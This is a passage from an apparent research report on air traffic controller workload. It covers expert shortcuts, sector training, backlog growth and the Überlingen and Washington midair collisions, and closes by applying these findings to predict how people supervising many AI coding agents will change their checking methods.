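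Bisseret concluded that experts make rough judgments and err on the side of safety, because precise calculations take time they need for other work. Trainees had not yet learned to factor the risk of a collision into their decisions, though they were no doubt just as worried about one.

Giving more instructions can therefore take less time than judging every pair of aircraft precisely. In an invented example, a controller has to judge 30 pairs an hour, three of which would lose separation. A precise judgment takes 40 seconds, a rough one takes 10, and an instruction takes 20. A controller who judges precisely and acts on three pairs needs 30 × 40 + 3 × 20 = 1,260 seconds, or 21 minutes. One who judges roughly and acts on ten pairs needs 30 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes. But seven flights get a turn or a new altitude that they didn't need, and the instructions take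 up more than three times as much radio time.

Another explanation, from Loft and colleagues, is that experts allow for more uncertainty about how aircraft will fly. They showed 36 pairs of cruising aircraft to 13 controllers in Brisbane, who averaged 15 years' experience, and to seven trainees with one year of training. For each pair, the participants used measuring tools on the display and said whether they would intervene. Both groups always intervened when the aircraft were on course to pass within five miles of each other. When the predicted gap was larger, the experts intervened more often than the trainees.

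A simple model closely matched both groups' answers. It assumes that experts allow for speeds 2 percent above or below the displayed value and trainees for only 1 percent, with some random variation. Suppose two jets at 480 knots are on routes that cross at right angles, and should pass eight miles apart in 15 minutes. Each flies 120 miles in that time, so a 2 percent error puts it 2.4 miles ahead of or behind its expected position. If one is slow and the other fast, the gap can shrink by 2.4 × √2 = 3.4 miles, to 4.6, which is below the minimum, so the expert would act. The trainee would not, because a 1 percent error shrinks the gap only to 6.3 miles.

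Loft and colleagues calibrated the model on the same study, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts were also 13 years older than the trainees on average. In the Buckley study, older controllers tended to be more cautious and to delay traffic, so age may explain some of the difference.

The experiment helps a little in choosing between the two explanations. The participants judged one pair of aircraft at a time and only had to imagine being fairly busy, so the experts had little to gain from saving time. They used wide margins anyway, perhaps because they knew how much real aircraft vary, or out of a habit formed in heavier traffic. Both explanations could be true, since a controller who judges roughly needs a wide margin to be safe. But if saving effort is an important reason for the wide margins, experts should widen them as traffic rises, which Loft and colleagues did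 not test.

The trainees' greater accuracy may also mean less than it seems, because an expert may think two aircraft will probably miss each other and still turn one of them. In *Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko (2011) therefore separate judging the risk from deciding to act. They cite a 1978 study by Bouju in which experienced controllers judged 12 situations and in nine cases chose to act although they had diagnosed no conflict.

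Stankovic and colleagues asked 14 licensed controllers to rate the same pairs of aircraft for risk and for how likely they would be to intervene. The ratings averaged 7.3 for risk and 9.3 for likelihood of intervening. However, each controller rated three interventions (a new altitude, a new route or both), and the researchers used the highest of the three ratings. Using the highest rating would raise the average even if the controllers were no more inclined to intervene than their risk ratings implied.

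Risk ratings from the same 14 controllers also complicate the idea that experts are more cautious. In *Individual Differences in the Effect of Vertical Separation on Conflict Detection*, Stankovic, Loft and colleagues report that the controllers agreed about aircraft with no vertical separation. As separation rose to 2,000 and 4,000 feet, some controllers' ratings fell further than others', and the group with the larger drop was more experienced. These controllers were less cautious, which seems to contradict Bisseret.

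But the ratings concerned risk rather than action, and all 14 controllers were qualified. Only four considered vertical separation when deciding whether to intervene. It is hard to predict how far apart two aircraft will be while one is descending, and a controller who is going to act anyway can skip that step. Stankovic and colleagues argue that acting early, without carefully assessing the risk, can be an effective way to manage workload and keep an accurate picture of the traffic.

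### Learning the map and then the sector

Many low-effort methods depend on the layout of a particular sector, so trainees have to learn them there. Histon and Hansman reviewed how the FAA trained en route controllers and interviewed 13 controllers and training staff.

Trainees begin by drawing maps from memory. They receive a chart that shows only radio beacons, and add the airways, crossing points, distances and minimum altitudes. The chart at the FAA's academy has about 300 items to memorize, and those at the centers have up to 1,500. A controller who has memorized these items doesn't have to look up a radio frequency during a handoff. Instructors often complained that trainees who did not know their map were hard to teach.

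The map doesn't tell trainees how traffic uses the airspace. They learn that mostly on the job, by handling real traffic beside a licensed controller who can step in. Histon and Hansman use holding to illustrate three levels of knowledge:

1. General knowledge of what a holding pattern is and how to set one up.
2. Local knowledge of which beacon and altitudes to use in this sector.
3. Knowledge of how holding affects other traffic, such as when waiting aircraft block altitudes that departures from Albany need.

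Knowledge of how an instruction will affect the rest of the sector is considered the most critical and the hardest to teach. With it, an expert can see at once what a trainee would have to work out.

Another of their examples concerns a tailwind. Suppose an aircraft has to descend 10,000 feet before it leaves the sector, at 2,000 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 420 knots, the descent takes five minutes and covers 35 miles. Adding a 60-knot tailwind increases the distance to 40 miles. If the aircraft has only 38 miles to fly in the sector, the controller has to ask the previous sector to start the descent. The earlier descent changes the aircraft's altitude on arrival and may bring it into conflict with the previous sector's traffic. An expert can recognize the whole problem from the wind forecast.

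American en route controllers typically qualify for a group of five to seven sectors after three to five years of training. Even skilled controllers who transfer to another center start near the beginning, although they skip the academy. They still know how holding works in general, but they have to learn where holding aircraft get in the way in their new sectors.

Shortcuts that work well in one sector may also be less useful in another. In Boston Center's high-altitude sectors, the share of aircraft in level flight ranged from 40 to 70 percent. Grouping traffic by altitude helps much more when most aircraft are level. Low sectors also differ in terrain. One of Histon and Hansman's interviewees counted 30 different minimum altitudes at Fort Worth Center and 103 at Seattle Center.

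MITRE has proposed letting experienced controllers work unfamiliar high-altitude sectors when traffic is light and simple. Controllers in early simulations said that knowing the sector was important, particularly in heavier traffic and where aircraft were climbing or descending. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it suggests that sector-specific shortcuts account for part of experts' advantage in heavy traffic.

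Histon and Hansman propose making some high-altitude sectors more alike so that controllers can move between them with little retraining. But many local routes and procedures exist because they make a sector's traffic easier to handle, so standardizing them could shorten training while giving controllers more work every day.

### One conflict, two controllers

Suppose the two jets in the earlier example are both at 35,000 feet, one flying east and the other north. By local agreement, the northbound jet must be at 31,000 feet when it leaves the sector. The table shows how a trainee and an expert might handle the jets, with invented times. It divides the work into detection, planning, implementation and monitoring, the stages that Navia and colleagues use to analyze conflicts.

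| Stage | Trainee | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compares the northbound jet with other aircraft one by one (30 s) | Looks first at the point where the routes cross (10 s) |
| Planning | Measures the gap, finds eight miles and decides to wait (30 s) | Doesn't measure, but checks that the altitudes below are free (10 s) |
| Rechecking | Checks four times, and sees the gap shrink to six miles (40 s) | None |
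| Implementation | Turns the northbound jet, turns it back and later clears it to descend (30 s) | Clears it to descend now (10 s) |
| Monitoring | Watches the jets pass (10 s) | Checks that the jet has gone below 34,000 feet (5 s) |
| Total | 140 s | 35 s |

The expert saves time mainly by knowing a solution that uses an instruction the jet needs anyway. Each instruction takes the expert and the trainee equally long. With ten such pairs an hour, the trainee would need about 23 minutes and the expert about six. In light traffic, the trainee has time for the slower method, which may be better for the flight because descending early usually burns more fuel and the jets might have passed safely without any instruction.

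Beginners can fail to detect a conflict or to plan a solution, as the Madrid students did in the two planted conflicts. Students who resolved the harder conflict typically gave at least two instructions. Navia and colleagues had no expert group, so their study doesn't show whether experts would have done better at both detection and planning.

In one experiment they cite, researchers showed novices how experts scanned the display, and the novices' false alarms then fell by about 70 percent. The experiment resembles the proposed test in which trainees get help with where to look, and it suggests they can learn some of that skill quickly. But Bisseret's experts acted on many pairs of aircraft that would have stayed safely apart, so fewer false alarms may not mean novices have learned to decide as experts do.

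### What practiced methods can hide

The expert in the example looked first at the crossing point, because conflicts usually happen there. Suppose a third aircraft has left its route to avoid a storm and is flying level at 33,000 feet, 20 miles before the crossing. An expert who checks only the usual traffic below might clear the northbound jet to descend into its path. The trainee, who compares aircraft one by one, might notice the third aircraft.

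The same expectations help controllers notice a missed turn, but they are more dangerous when the exception doesn't show on the radar display. A flight on the normal route with an unusual turn later in its flight plan looks like the others until it turns. An experiment could plant both kinds of exception in the same traffic and compare how often experts and trainees notice them. The studies of conflict judgments described here don't test this, because they presented aircraft in simple pairs, without a familiar flow of traffic.

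On-the-job training gives controllers much less practice with unusual situations than with routine ones, because they can practice only with the traffic and weather that occur. Histon and Hansman note that a trainee is very unlikely to see a runway closed for snow in July or a thunderstorm in January. Instructors also have to let trainees make mistakes and recover from them, but cannot let aircraft get too close together. A controller may therefore qualify with well-practiced methods for normal days but little practice in recognizing when they don't apply.

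Knowing more methods can also cause mistakes. Histon and Hansman discuss giving controllers alternative routes to use when storms block the normal ones. Controllers would not have to improvise, but they would have to learn a separate set of simplifications for each route and might apply the wrong set.

Experienced controllers may also be unaware of the simplifications they use, which makes these simplifications hard to teach. If an instructor says only "descend the northbounds early", a trainee may copy the instruction without knowing that the instructor first checked the altitudes below. Histon and Hansman point out that instructors and trainees see the same traffic differently, and that instructors must recognize this to teach well. Because experts may not be aware of what they ignore, researchers can't rely on interviews alone to find out.

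Practiced methods can hinder controllers when the equipment changes. Dijkstra and Tisza, of the Dutch air traffic service and EUROCONTROL, argue that novices may sometimes be better than experts for testing a display that significantly changes how controllers work. If experts do badly with the new display at first, it may be poor, or they may still be working as they did with the old one. Dijkstra and Tisza propose going through the steps of a task to find where the new display would require an expert to abandon learned practice.

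## What happens when no cheaper method is left

A controller who has already changed to less demanding methods has little left to cut when something goes wrong.

In the earlier approach-control example, the controller has 50 minutes available in the hour and saves 1.5 minutes for each individually planned flight moved to the standard path. Suppose an aircraft with engine trouble now needs ten minutes of the controller's time.

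| Arrivals per hour | Minutes of work before the emergency | Minutes the controller can free | Fewest minutes of work with the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 18 | 40 |
| 16 | 49 | 9 | 50 |
| 18 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Before the emergency, the workloads differ by only two minutes. But a controller with 16 arrivals has just enough time for the extra work, while one with 18 is five minutes short.

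### How a controller falls behind

Delayed tasks often become harder. If a controller notices early that two aircraft will conflict, one altitude change may be enough. A few minutes later, the controller may have to turn both aircraft, check that they are turning, and return them to their routes. That leaves less time to look ahead, so the controller finds the next conflict late too and ends up reacting to conflicts instead of planning.

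Suppose a controller receives 5.5 tasks a minute and each takes 10 seconds, for a total of 55 seconds of work per minute. A surge then brings seven tasks a minute for five minutes. The table compares the results when late tasks still take 10 seconds and when they take 15. It assumes that the controller does the tasks in order and drops none.

| | Late tasks take 10 seconds | Late tasks take 15 seconds |
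|---|---|---|
| Tasks waiting when the surge ends | 5 | 13 |
| Tasks waiting ten minutes later, at 5.5 new tasks a minute | 0 | 28 |
| New tasks a minute at which the backlog shrinks | Fewer than 6 | Fewer than 4 |

A controller can keep falling further behind even after traffic returns to a level that was manageable before the surge. Dropping optional tasks early would prevent this, but a controller who has already dropped them cannot reduce the workload this way.

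The controller's picture of the traffic also gets worse. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, explains why in its account of the midair collision near Überlingen. People who divide their attention between demanding tasks can't analyze everything they see, so they fill the gaps from memory. A controller who fills a gap with a wrong assumption may not realize that anything is missing, and so has no reason to search for it or ask for help.

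To recover, the controller has to reduce the incoming work to below its earlier level, at least for a while. The controller can ask colleagues in neighboring sectors to keep their aircraft, put arrivals into holding patterns, or have another controller take over part of the work. Holding also gives the controller time to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic. These measures take some effort to set up, so they work best before the controller is badly behind.

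### The same traffic after a busy or a quiet period

The backlog example suggests that the previous few minutes can determine whether a controller copes with the present traffic. In *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control*, Edwards, Martin and colleagues (2017) used a NASA simulation to test how changes in traffic affect controllers. Eight retired controllers, with 22 to 31 years' experience, handled arrivals to Phoenix and flights passing through the same sector. They had to keep aircraft apart and deliver each arrival to a set point within 30 seconds of its scheduled time.

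Each session lasted 90 minutes and included three 20-minute periods of steady traffic, with gradual changes between them. Traffic went from high to low to high in some sessions, and from low to high to low in others. Periods with the same traffic level had the same numbers of aircraft and arrivals. In half of the sessions analyzed, software found and resolved conflicts, leaving the controllers to manage the arrival schedule and monitor the software. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes.

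| Traffic pattern | Who handled conflicts | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, high | Controller | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| High, low, high | Software | 3.48 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| Low, high, low | Controller | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| Low, high, low | Software | 2.59 | 3.60 | 3.01 |

When the controllers handled conflicts themselves, they rated the last quiet period significantly higher than the first, although the traffic was equivalent. With the software, the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.061). Edwards and colleagues say that leftover work can't explain the increase, because the controllers had cleared any remaining delays during the ten-minute change in traffic.

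The preceding busy period may not explain it either. The quiet period in the middle of the high-low-high sessions also followed a busy one, but its rating of 2.87 was close to the 2.78 that controllers gave when they started a session with light traffic. The last quiet period came an hour into the session, so the controllers may have been tired. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a quiet start bored them and made later work feel harder, while a quiet period after heavy traffic let them recover. Both explanations fit the ratings, and eight people are too few to show which is right.

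The controllers' ratings also began to rise slightly before traffic did and to fall slightly after it did. The early rise fits the Australian experiment in which controllers attributed their workload largely to traffic they expected. The late fall may reflect unfinished work or the time needed to update the picture. Building the picture is harder for a controller who takes over a sector that is already busy than for one who builds it as traffic grows.

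Little of this showed in the controllers' performance. They delivered about 90 percent of arrivals on target, with or without the software. In the low-high-low sessions, workload and arrival delay were almost uncorrelated. But when the controllers handled conflicts themselves, arrival delays varied more toward the end. The standard deviation of the delay was 21 seconds in the last busy period, compared with 13 or 14 in the other busy periods, and 16 seconds in the last quiet period, compared with about 10 in the other quiet periods. There was no comparable increase in the sessions with software.

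Delays also rose around the times when the researchers had planned conflicts. The controllers had apparently let aircraft run late to make sure they stayed apart, even when the software was responsible for handling conflicts.

The changes in traffic were gradual and the controllers expected them, so the study doesn't show how people handle a sudden surge. Edwards and colleagues report that laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for rare signals, have had mixed results on changes in demand. In one, the changes had no effect on overall performance, whether or not people expected them. In others, performance changed after demand shifted from low to high or from high to low.

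### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Traffic was light, and just before the collision the controller was handling only these two aircraft on one radio frequency and a late Airbus on another.

The BFU report describes how the controller adapted to a series of difficulties. The times are in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local time.

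| Time | Difficulty | How the controller adapted | What made the situation more fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:13 | Technicians switched the radar to a backup mode | Used a minimum separation of seven miles instead of five | The visual conflict warning was off, which the controller didn't know |
| About 21:15 | The second controller left to rest | Did both radar controllers' jobs | Nobody else was checking the traffic |
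| After 21:23 | Technicians switched off the direct telephone lines | Used the backup telephone system | The backup system had a fault |
| About 21:31 | A delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen | Worked at a second desk with its own display and radio | The controller couldn't transmit on both frequencies from one desk |
| Up to 21:34 | Seven calls to Friedrichshafen failed | Tried another number and looked for a way around the telephone | The calls took attention away from the other two aircraft |

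The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 21:30:11, while flying at about 36,000 feet. The Boeing had just reached the same altitude, and the two were 64 miles apart on crossing paths. The controller had until 21:33:49, more than three and a half minutes, to instruct the Tupolev to descend at a normal rate in time to preserve separation. The instruction takes a few seconds to give, but the controller was busy with the Airbus and did not notice the conflict.

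Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did notice it, because their own warning system sounded an alarm at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through.

At 21:34:49, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other and work independently of controllers, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

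The controller saw the Tupolev descend, thought the conflict was over, and turned to the Airbus, whose crew was calling. That call overlapped with the Boeing crew's report of a TCAS descent, which the controller did not hear. The Tupolev and the Boeing collided at 21:35:32.

The controller's divided attention was only one of several causes.

| Cause | Role in the accident | What could have prevented the collision |
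|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks | The controller noticed the conflict about a minute too late | Regular checks of the upper airspace |
| Equipment | The visual warning and direct telephone lines were off | A visual warning about two and a half minutes before the collision |
| Staffing | One controller did several jobs | A second controller watching the traffic |
| Conflicting instructions | One crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS | Both crews following TCAS accurately |

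Competing tasks help explain why the aircraft lost separation, but not why they collided. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. It also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The accident is also an imperfect example of a controller running out of methods, because the controller had exhausted only the options that came to mind. The controller could have called back the resting colleague or asked the assistant to handle the telephone calls. The controller also didn't know that a mobile phone was available at the supervisor's desk or that two specialists on duty that night could help.

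The BFU explains that the controller's workload "increased subtly and continuously". Each adaptation was a reasonable response to the latest difficulty, and the controller believed the situation was manageable. Nobody compared the combined demands with what one person could handle. A supervisor would normally have done this, but at night the controllers had to take on some of the supervisor's duties without training for them.

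### Twelve aircraft over Washington

Traffic played a larger part in the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists controller workload among the safety issues. One tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, which are normally handled from separate positions.

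In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) presented the board's findings that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, but considered the traffic manageable once one or two helicopters had left. Traffic rose again about 90 seconds before the collision. There were ten aircraft at the first peak and twelve at the second, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal article *Investigator describes intense air traffic at time of deadly midair collision*.

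The tower's controllers already saved work by letting helicopter pilots who could see an airplane take responsibility for avoiding it, and they tried to arrange this as early as possible. Wilson notes that this had worked repeatedly, so the controller expected it to work again, and high workload made it harder to notice that it was failing. Because the controllers already used this method routinely, it gave them little extra relief when traffic rose. The tower could have assigned the helicopters to a second controller, but this would have been of little use unless it was done before the surge.

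The NTSB named high workload from the combined positions as a cause, along with the lack of a process for assessing risks as they arose. It also blamed the design of the helicopter routes, overreliance on pilots seeing one another, and the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear. As at Überlingen, the accident can't show how much of the risk came from workload alone.

### A breaking point or a gradual decline?

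In both accidents, the controller seemed to be coping until shortly before the collision. This is only weak evidence that performance breaks down suddenly at some limit, because investigators study cases that ended badly, and many controllers may have passed through similar moments without an accident. Researchers need to measure safety over a wide range of traffic to find out whether there is a sharp limit.

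Most researchers assume that higher workload makes air traffic control less safe, but few have tested this. For *A Systematic Literature Review on Complexity–Safety Correlation Models Towards Safety-Conscious Arrival Management*, Förster and Fricke (2024) searched four databases and reviewed 72 publications in detail. They found only six models that quantified how traffic complexity or workload relates to safety.

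The models vary widely in how much of the variance in safety they explain (*R*²).

| What the model uses | Safety measure | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, complexity and staffing | Near midair collisions | 61% or 81%, depending on the type of airspace |
| Number of aircraft in the sector | Operational errors | 99% |
| Complexity and workload ratings | "Propensity", a EUROCONTROL safety measure | 30% |
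| Complexity | Collision probability | Less than 45% |
| Complexity | Collision risk | 50% |
| Daily flights or a complexity score | Potential losses of separation | 88% or 91% |

These figures are not directly comparable. Daily totals smooth out much of the variation between controllers and moments, so they are easier to predict than results from a single session. More flights also create more chances for two aircraft to meet, even if controllers work equally well on busy and quiet days. A high figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workload impairs controllers.

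The operational-error model comes closest to answering the question. An operational error is an American term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft far enough apart. With *n* aircraft in a sector, the estimated number of errors per million hours is

2.6279 × *n*^2.479.

This gives about 790 errors with ten aircraft and 4,400 with twenty, or 5.6 times as many. The number of aircraft pairs rises only 4.2 times, from 45 to 190, so the error rate per pair increases by about a third. Controllers may be checking each pair less carefully, or the traffic may be more complicated in other ways. Murphy (2007) used similar results to argue for automation in *NextGen and Safety*.

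The fitted curve is a power law, which is always smooth, so it can't show whether errors jump suddenly at some traffic load. On this curve, going from 20 to 21 aircraft raises the error rate by about 13 percent. Averaging across controllers can also hide sharp limits. Suppose ten controllers each work perfectly up to a personal limit and then fail, one at 11 aircraft, the next at 12, and so on up to 20. The share who fail rises by 10 percentage points with each additional aircraft, even though each controller fails suddenly.

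Supervisors also try to prevent the most informative situations by splitting busy sectors and restricting traffic. Controllers may therefore handle 20 aircraft mainly when the traffic is simple, and their error rate in those cases could be much lower than it would be with 20 aircraft in difficult traffic.

Average performance can therefore decline gradually even if each controller has a sharp limit. The backlog example shows how such a limit could arise, and losses of separation increased sharply above ten aircraft in the MIT merging task. But the limit probably varies with the traffic, the equipment and the controller's state, so a fixed number of aircraft is a poor safety threshold.

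Very low workload may also be dangerous. Förster and Fricke cite boredom and distraction as possible reasons, and one study they reviewed found more safety events when workload was lower. The BFU thought that a lone controller on an ordinary quiet night was more at risk from too little work than from too much.

### Early signs of overload

Some signs of overload come from the traffic itself. Pfleiderer and Manning (2007) compared periods with operational errors with routine periods. In high-altitude sectors, the combination that best predicted errors was the number of heading changes, the number of climbing or descending aircraft, and how long the controller handled each flight. In a similar FAA comparison of low-altitude sectors at Indianapolis Center, the best predictors were crossing flight paths, handoffs and "point-outs", in which a controller gets permission for an aircraft to enter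 a neighbor's airspace without changing radio frequency. These three measures classified 75 percent of the periods correctly.

Other signs come from the controller's behavior.

| Sign | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Results on a secondary goal become erratic | Arrival delays varied more late in the NASA sessions | Only eight controllers, and only without the conflict software |
| Pilots have to repeat calls | The Zurich controller often missed calls or answered only after a repeat | Pilots on the two frequencies couldn't hear each other and sometimes spoke at once |
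| Instructions come late or contain mistakes | The Zurich controller gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong direction for the Boeing | Separation was already lost |
| The controller feels overwhelmed | The Washington controller did, 10 to 15 minutes before the collision | The feeling passed before the traffic rose again |
| The traffic needs more turns and coordination | Error periods differed from routine ones in the two American comparisons | This may reflect difficult traffic rather than an overloaded controller |

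Erratic results on a secondary goal may be the most useful of these signs, because they can appear while aircraft are still safely apart. Spacing at the exit also worsened before separation did in the merging task. A supervisor would need to know what is normal for each controller and sector, since a controller may also leave wide gaps between arrivals as a sensible way to save effort.

None of these signs is accurate enough to identify overload on its own. Suppose one period in 1,000 leads to an operational error, and a warning system classifies 75 percent of both error and routine periods correctly. In 10,000 periods, it would give about 2,500 false alarms and detect seven or eight of the ten real cases. The system would be useless if each alarm closed part of the airspace, but it might be worthwhile if alarms were less frequent and only prompted a supervisor to look at the sector and offer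 help. Requiring two signs at once is one way to reduce the number of alarms.

The supervisor also has to be alert enough to respond. At Washington, the supervisor had been working for more than four hours, including over two in the supervisor's position. Wilson concluded that this had probably reduced the supervisor's ability to assess risks. The controllers' labor agreement required relief breaks for controllers, but no such rule covered supervisors.

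## What the findings predict for people supervising many agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little instruction along the way. A programmer might run several agents, each of which looks for a different fault in a company's ordering software and writes a fix. The agents keep working while the programmer reads what one of them has done, much as aircraft keep flying while a controller talks to one pilot. If people adapt to more agents as controllers adapt to more aircraft, the controller studies predict how the programmer's working methods will change as the number of agents grows.

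Unlike aircraft in flight, most agents can stop and wait, and the programmer usually decides how many to start. Agents on separate projects don't interfere with each other, so the work of supervising them grows roughly in proportion to their number. If they all change the same program, any two changes might clash, so the work can grow much faster, as it does with aircraft on crossing routes.

### Neglect time and fan-out

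Robot researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably while unattended. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. They call the number of robots that one person can run fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

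Suppose an agent works on a fault for 20 minutes, and the programmer then needs 4 minutes to review the fix and assign the next fault. Each agent takes up 4 of every 24 minutes of the programmer's time, so the programmer can run 24 / 4 = 6 agents.

Measured fan-out depends heavily on the robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave each person 18 robots and had them race to find ten targets in simulated mazes. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving if the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a path around nearby ones. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1.

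Olsen and Wood's first measurements of neglect time were too high because users redirected a robot before it got stuck, either because they saw a dead end ahead or because they didn't trust it to get past an obstacle. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the person's working method.

The formula also assumes that the person attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time:

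fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each agent in the example waits 4 minutes for attention, fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people who supervised four simulated drones, and counting the waits lowered the estimated limit by 36 to 67 percent. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused most of the delay, 63 percent in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones.

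Averages can hide such waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) bases an estimate on one robot that needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work with a test tube. Ten such robots would take up 31 percent of an operator's time, and by the same arithmetic 32 would take up 98 percent. But several robots may need help at once, as the paper acknowledges. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying below that level would limit an operator to 22 of these robots.

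Like the time-line analysis of controllers' work, the fan-out formula treats interaction time as fixed. But the programmer can keep 8 agents busy by cutting each review to just under 3 minutes, or 20 agents by cutting it to about 1 minute. The programmer can also lengthen neglect time by accepting worse work, since neglect time ends only when the work is no longer acceptable. Shorter reviews and lower expectations correspond to the less demanding procedures and relaxed standards that Sperandio described. Fan-out is therefore of little use unless researchers also report how people worked and what standard they kept.

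### Four premises

The controller findings carry over to people with agents only if four things are true:

1. **The supervisor can feel the load.** Controllers hear pilots calling and notice when they fall behind. An agent that never asks a question may add work without adding pressure, although Krol's controllers did report more workload when they were only monitoring an aircraft.
2. **Cheaper methods exist.** Controllers have standard routes and holding stacks. A programmer can reuse instructions, rely on automated tests or review only a sample of fixes, but may have to work out these methods alone.
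3. **The supervisor knows the priorities.** The FAA ranks controllers' duties. An employer may ask for both more fixes and more careful ones without saying which matters more.
4. **The supervisor sees what a shortcut costs.** If a controller stacks arrivals that could have come straight in, the delay is visible on the radar display. A fault that the programmer missed may not show for weeks.

A supervisor who can't tell how heavy their workload is will keep using a slow method for too long. A supervisor who has no easier method to switch to will get busier with each added agent, and one who doesn't know the priorities may drop an essential check to finish something optional.

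### Six predictions for 2, 8 and 20 agents

The table applies the predictions to the programmer. The numbers of agents are only illustrations, because the number at which people change methods will depend on the task.

| Prediction | 2 agents | 8 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Less information about each agent | Reads the whole fix and the record of the agent's steps | Reads the fix | Reads the agent's summary |
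| 2. More standard instructions | Writes separate instructions for each fault | Fills in a template | Sends every agent the same text |
| 3. Optional improvements go first | Asks for tidier code | Asks only in important parts of the program | Accepts any code that works |
| 4. Silent checks thin out before output falls | Tries out every fix | Tries out half of them | Relies on the agents' own tests |
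| 5. Experienced people switch earlier and lose less | Little difference | The expert uses a template, while the newcomer still writes everything out | Both take shortcuts, but the expert misses fewer serious faults |
| 6. Performance holds, then falls quickly | Reviews everything on time | Still reviews nearly everything on time | Falls further behind every hour |

Sperandio found that controllers considered fewer variables in heavier traffic. The first prediction, based on this finding, is that people supervising more agents will check fewer kinds of information about each one. Shorter reviews alone would not confirm this, because time per agent has to fall once the working day is full. The prediction would be wrong if people with 20 agents looked at everything they had looked at with two, only faster.

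Supervisors are likely to give more standard instructions as they take on more agents. Sperandio found that controllers used simpler messages in heavy traffic, and Coeterier found that controllers' methods became more alike. It would count against this prediction if instructions to 20 agents varied as much as instructions to two. The faults must be equally varied in both cases, because similar faults call for similar instructions at any load.

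The third prediction is based on the MIT merging task, where shortcuts became less common well before losses of separation rose sharply. Similarly, the programmer would stop asking for tidier code before they stopped checking that the fixes work. The prediction would be wrong if people stopped doing both at the same point, or stopped checking the fixes first. It doesn't cover extreme overload, such as the "giving up" mode in the merging task.

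The prediction that people will skip silent checks before their output falls has weaker support. Observers found that tower controllers sometimes skipped runway scans, but the surveys did not compare light and heavy traffic. A test with agents would need planted faults, because the number of finished fixes doesn't show whether anyone tried them out. If people caught the same share of planted faults until output began to fall, the prediction would be wrong.

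The fifth prediction is based on Sperandio's observation that experienced controllers switched methods earlier. It would be wrong if experienced supervisors and newcomers switched at the same number of agents, or if the experienced ones switched earlier but missed just as many faults. Controllers may work the same sectors for years, whereas AI developers release new models often, so knowledge of one agent's usual mistakes may soon be out of date, and experience with the software may be more useful than experience with the agents.

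The sixth prediction rests on the sharp rise in separation losses in the merging task and on the fact that a backlog grows once work arrives faster than a person can handle it. Researchers would have to plot each person's results separately, since group averages can hide sharp limits. If most people's performance declined steadily from the third agent onward, that would refute the prediction. Researchers would also have to control how many agents are running, since a programmer who can pause a few may never reach the limit.

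### When errors surface late

A controller who tells an aircraft to level off at 31,000 feet can see within a few minutes whether it does, but a programmer supervising agents may learn of a bad fix only when a customer places an unusual order. Suppose the programmer approves 40 fixes a day, one in 50 has a serious hidden fault, and testing each fix would catch all of these faults. If the programmer stops testing and faults take 15 working days to surface, 12 faulty fixes will be in use before the first complaint arrives, and the programmer will have to look for them among 600.

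An agent can also appear to make good progress while going wrong. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that quickly gets closer to its target but is heading into a dead end, from which it will have to back out. A supervisor who measures neglect time by visible progress will leave such a robot alone for too long.

Late feedback hardly matters for the prediction about standard instructions, which save time whether or not errors show. It makes less thorough checking more likely, because nothing prompts the programmer to check more carefully again, but the cause may then be complacency rather than load. Lewis and Sycara, in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, describe complacency as trusting automation more than it deserves and no longer monitoring it closely enough. Researchers could test which is the cause by cutting the number of agents from 20 back to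 two. If checking recovers, load was probably the cause, and if it doesn't, misplaced trust or habit is more likely.

The inference from controllers to people supervising agents is weakest for the order in which people drop tasks and for the advantage of experience. People who never see the results of a skipped check may drop any task that nobody will miss this week, even an essential one. They also can't learn which checks are safe to skip, so years of practice may make them faster without improving their judgment. The sudden fall in performance may also go unnoticed, because the programmer could keep approving 40 fixes a day while the quality of those fixes collapses.

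### What operators of drones and robots did

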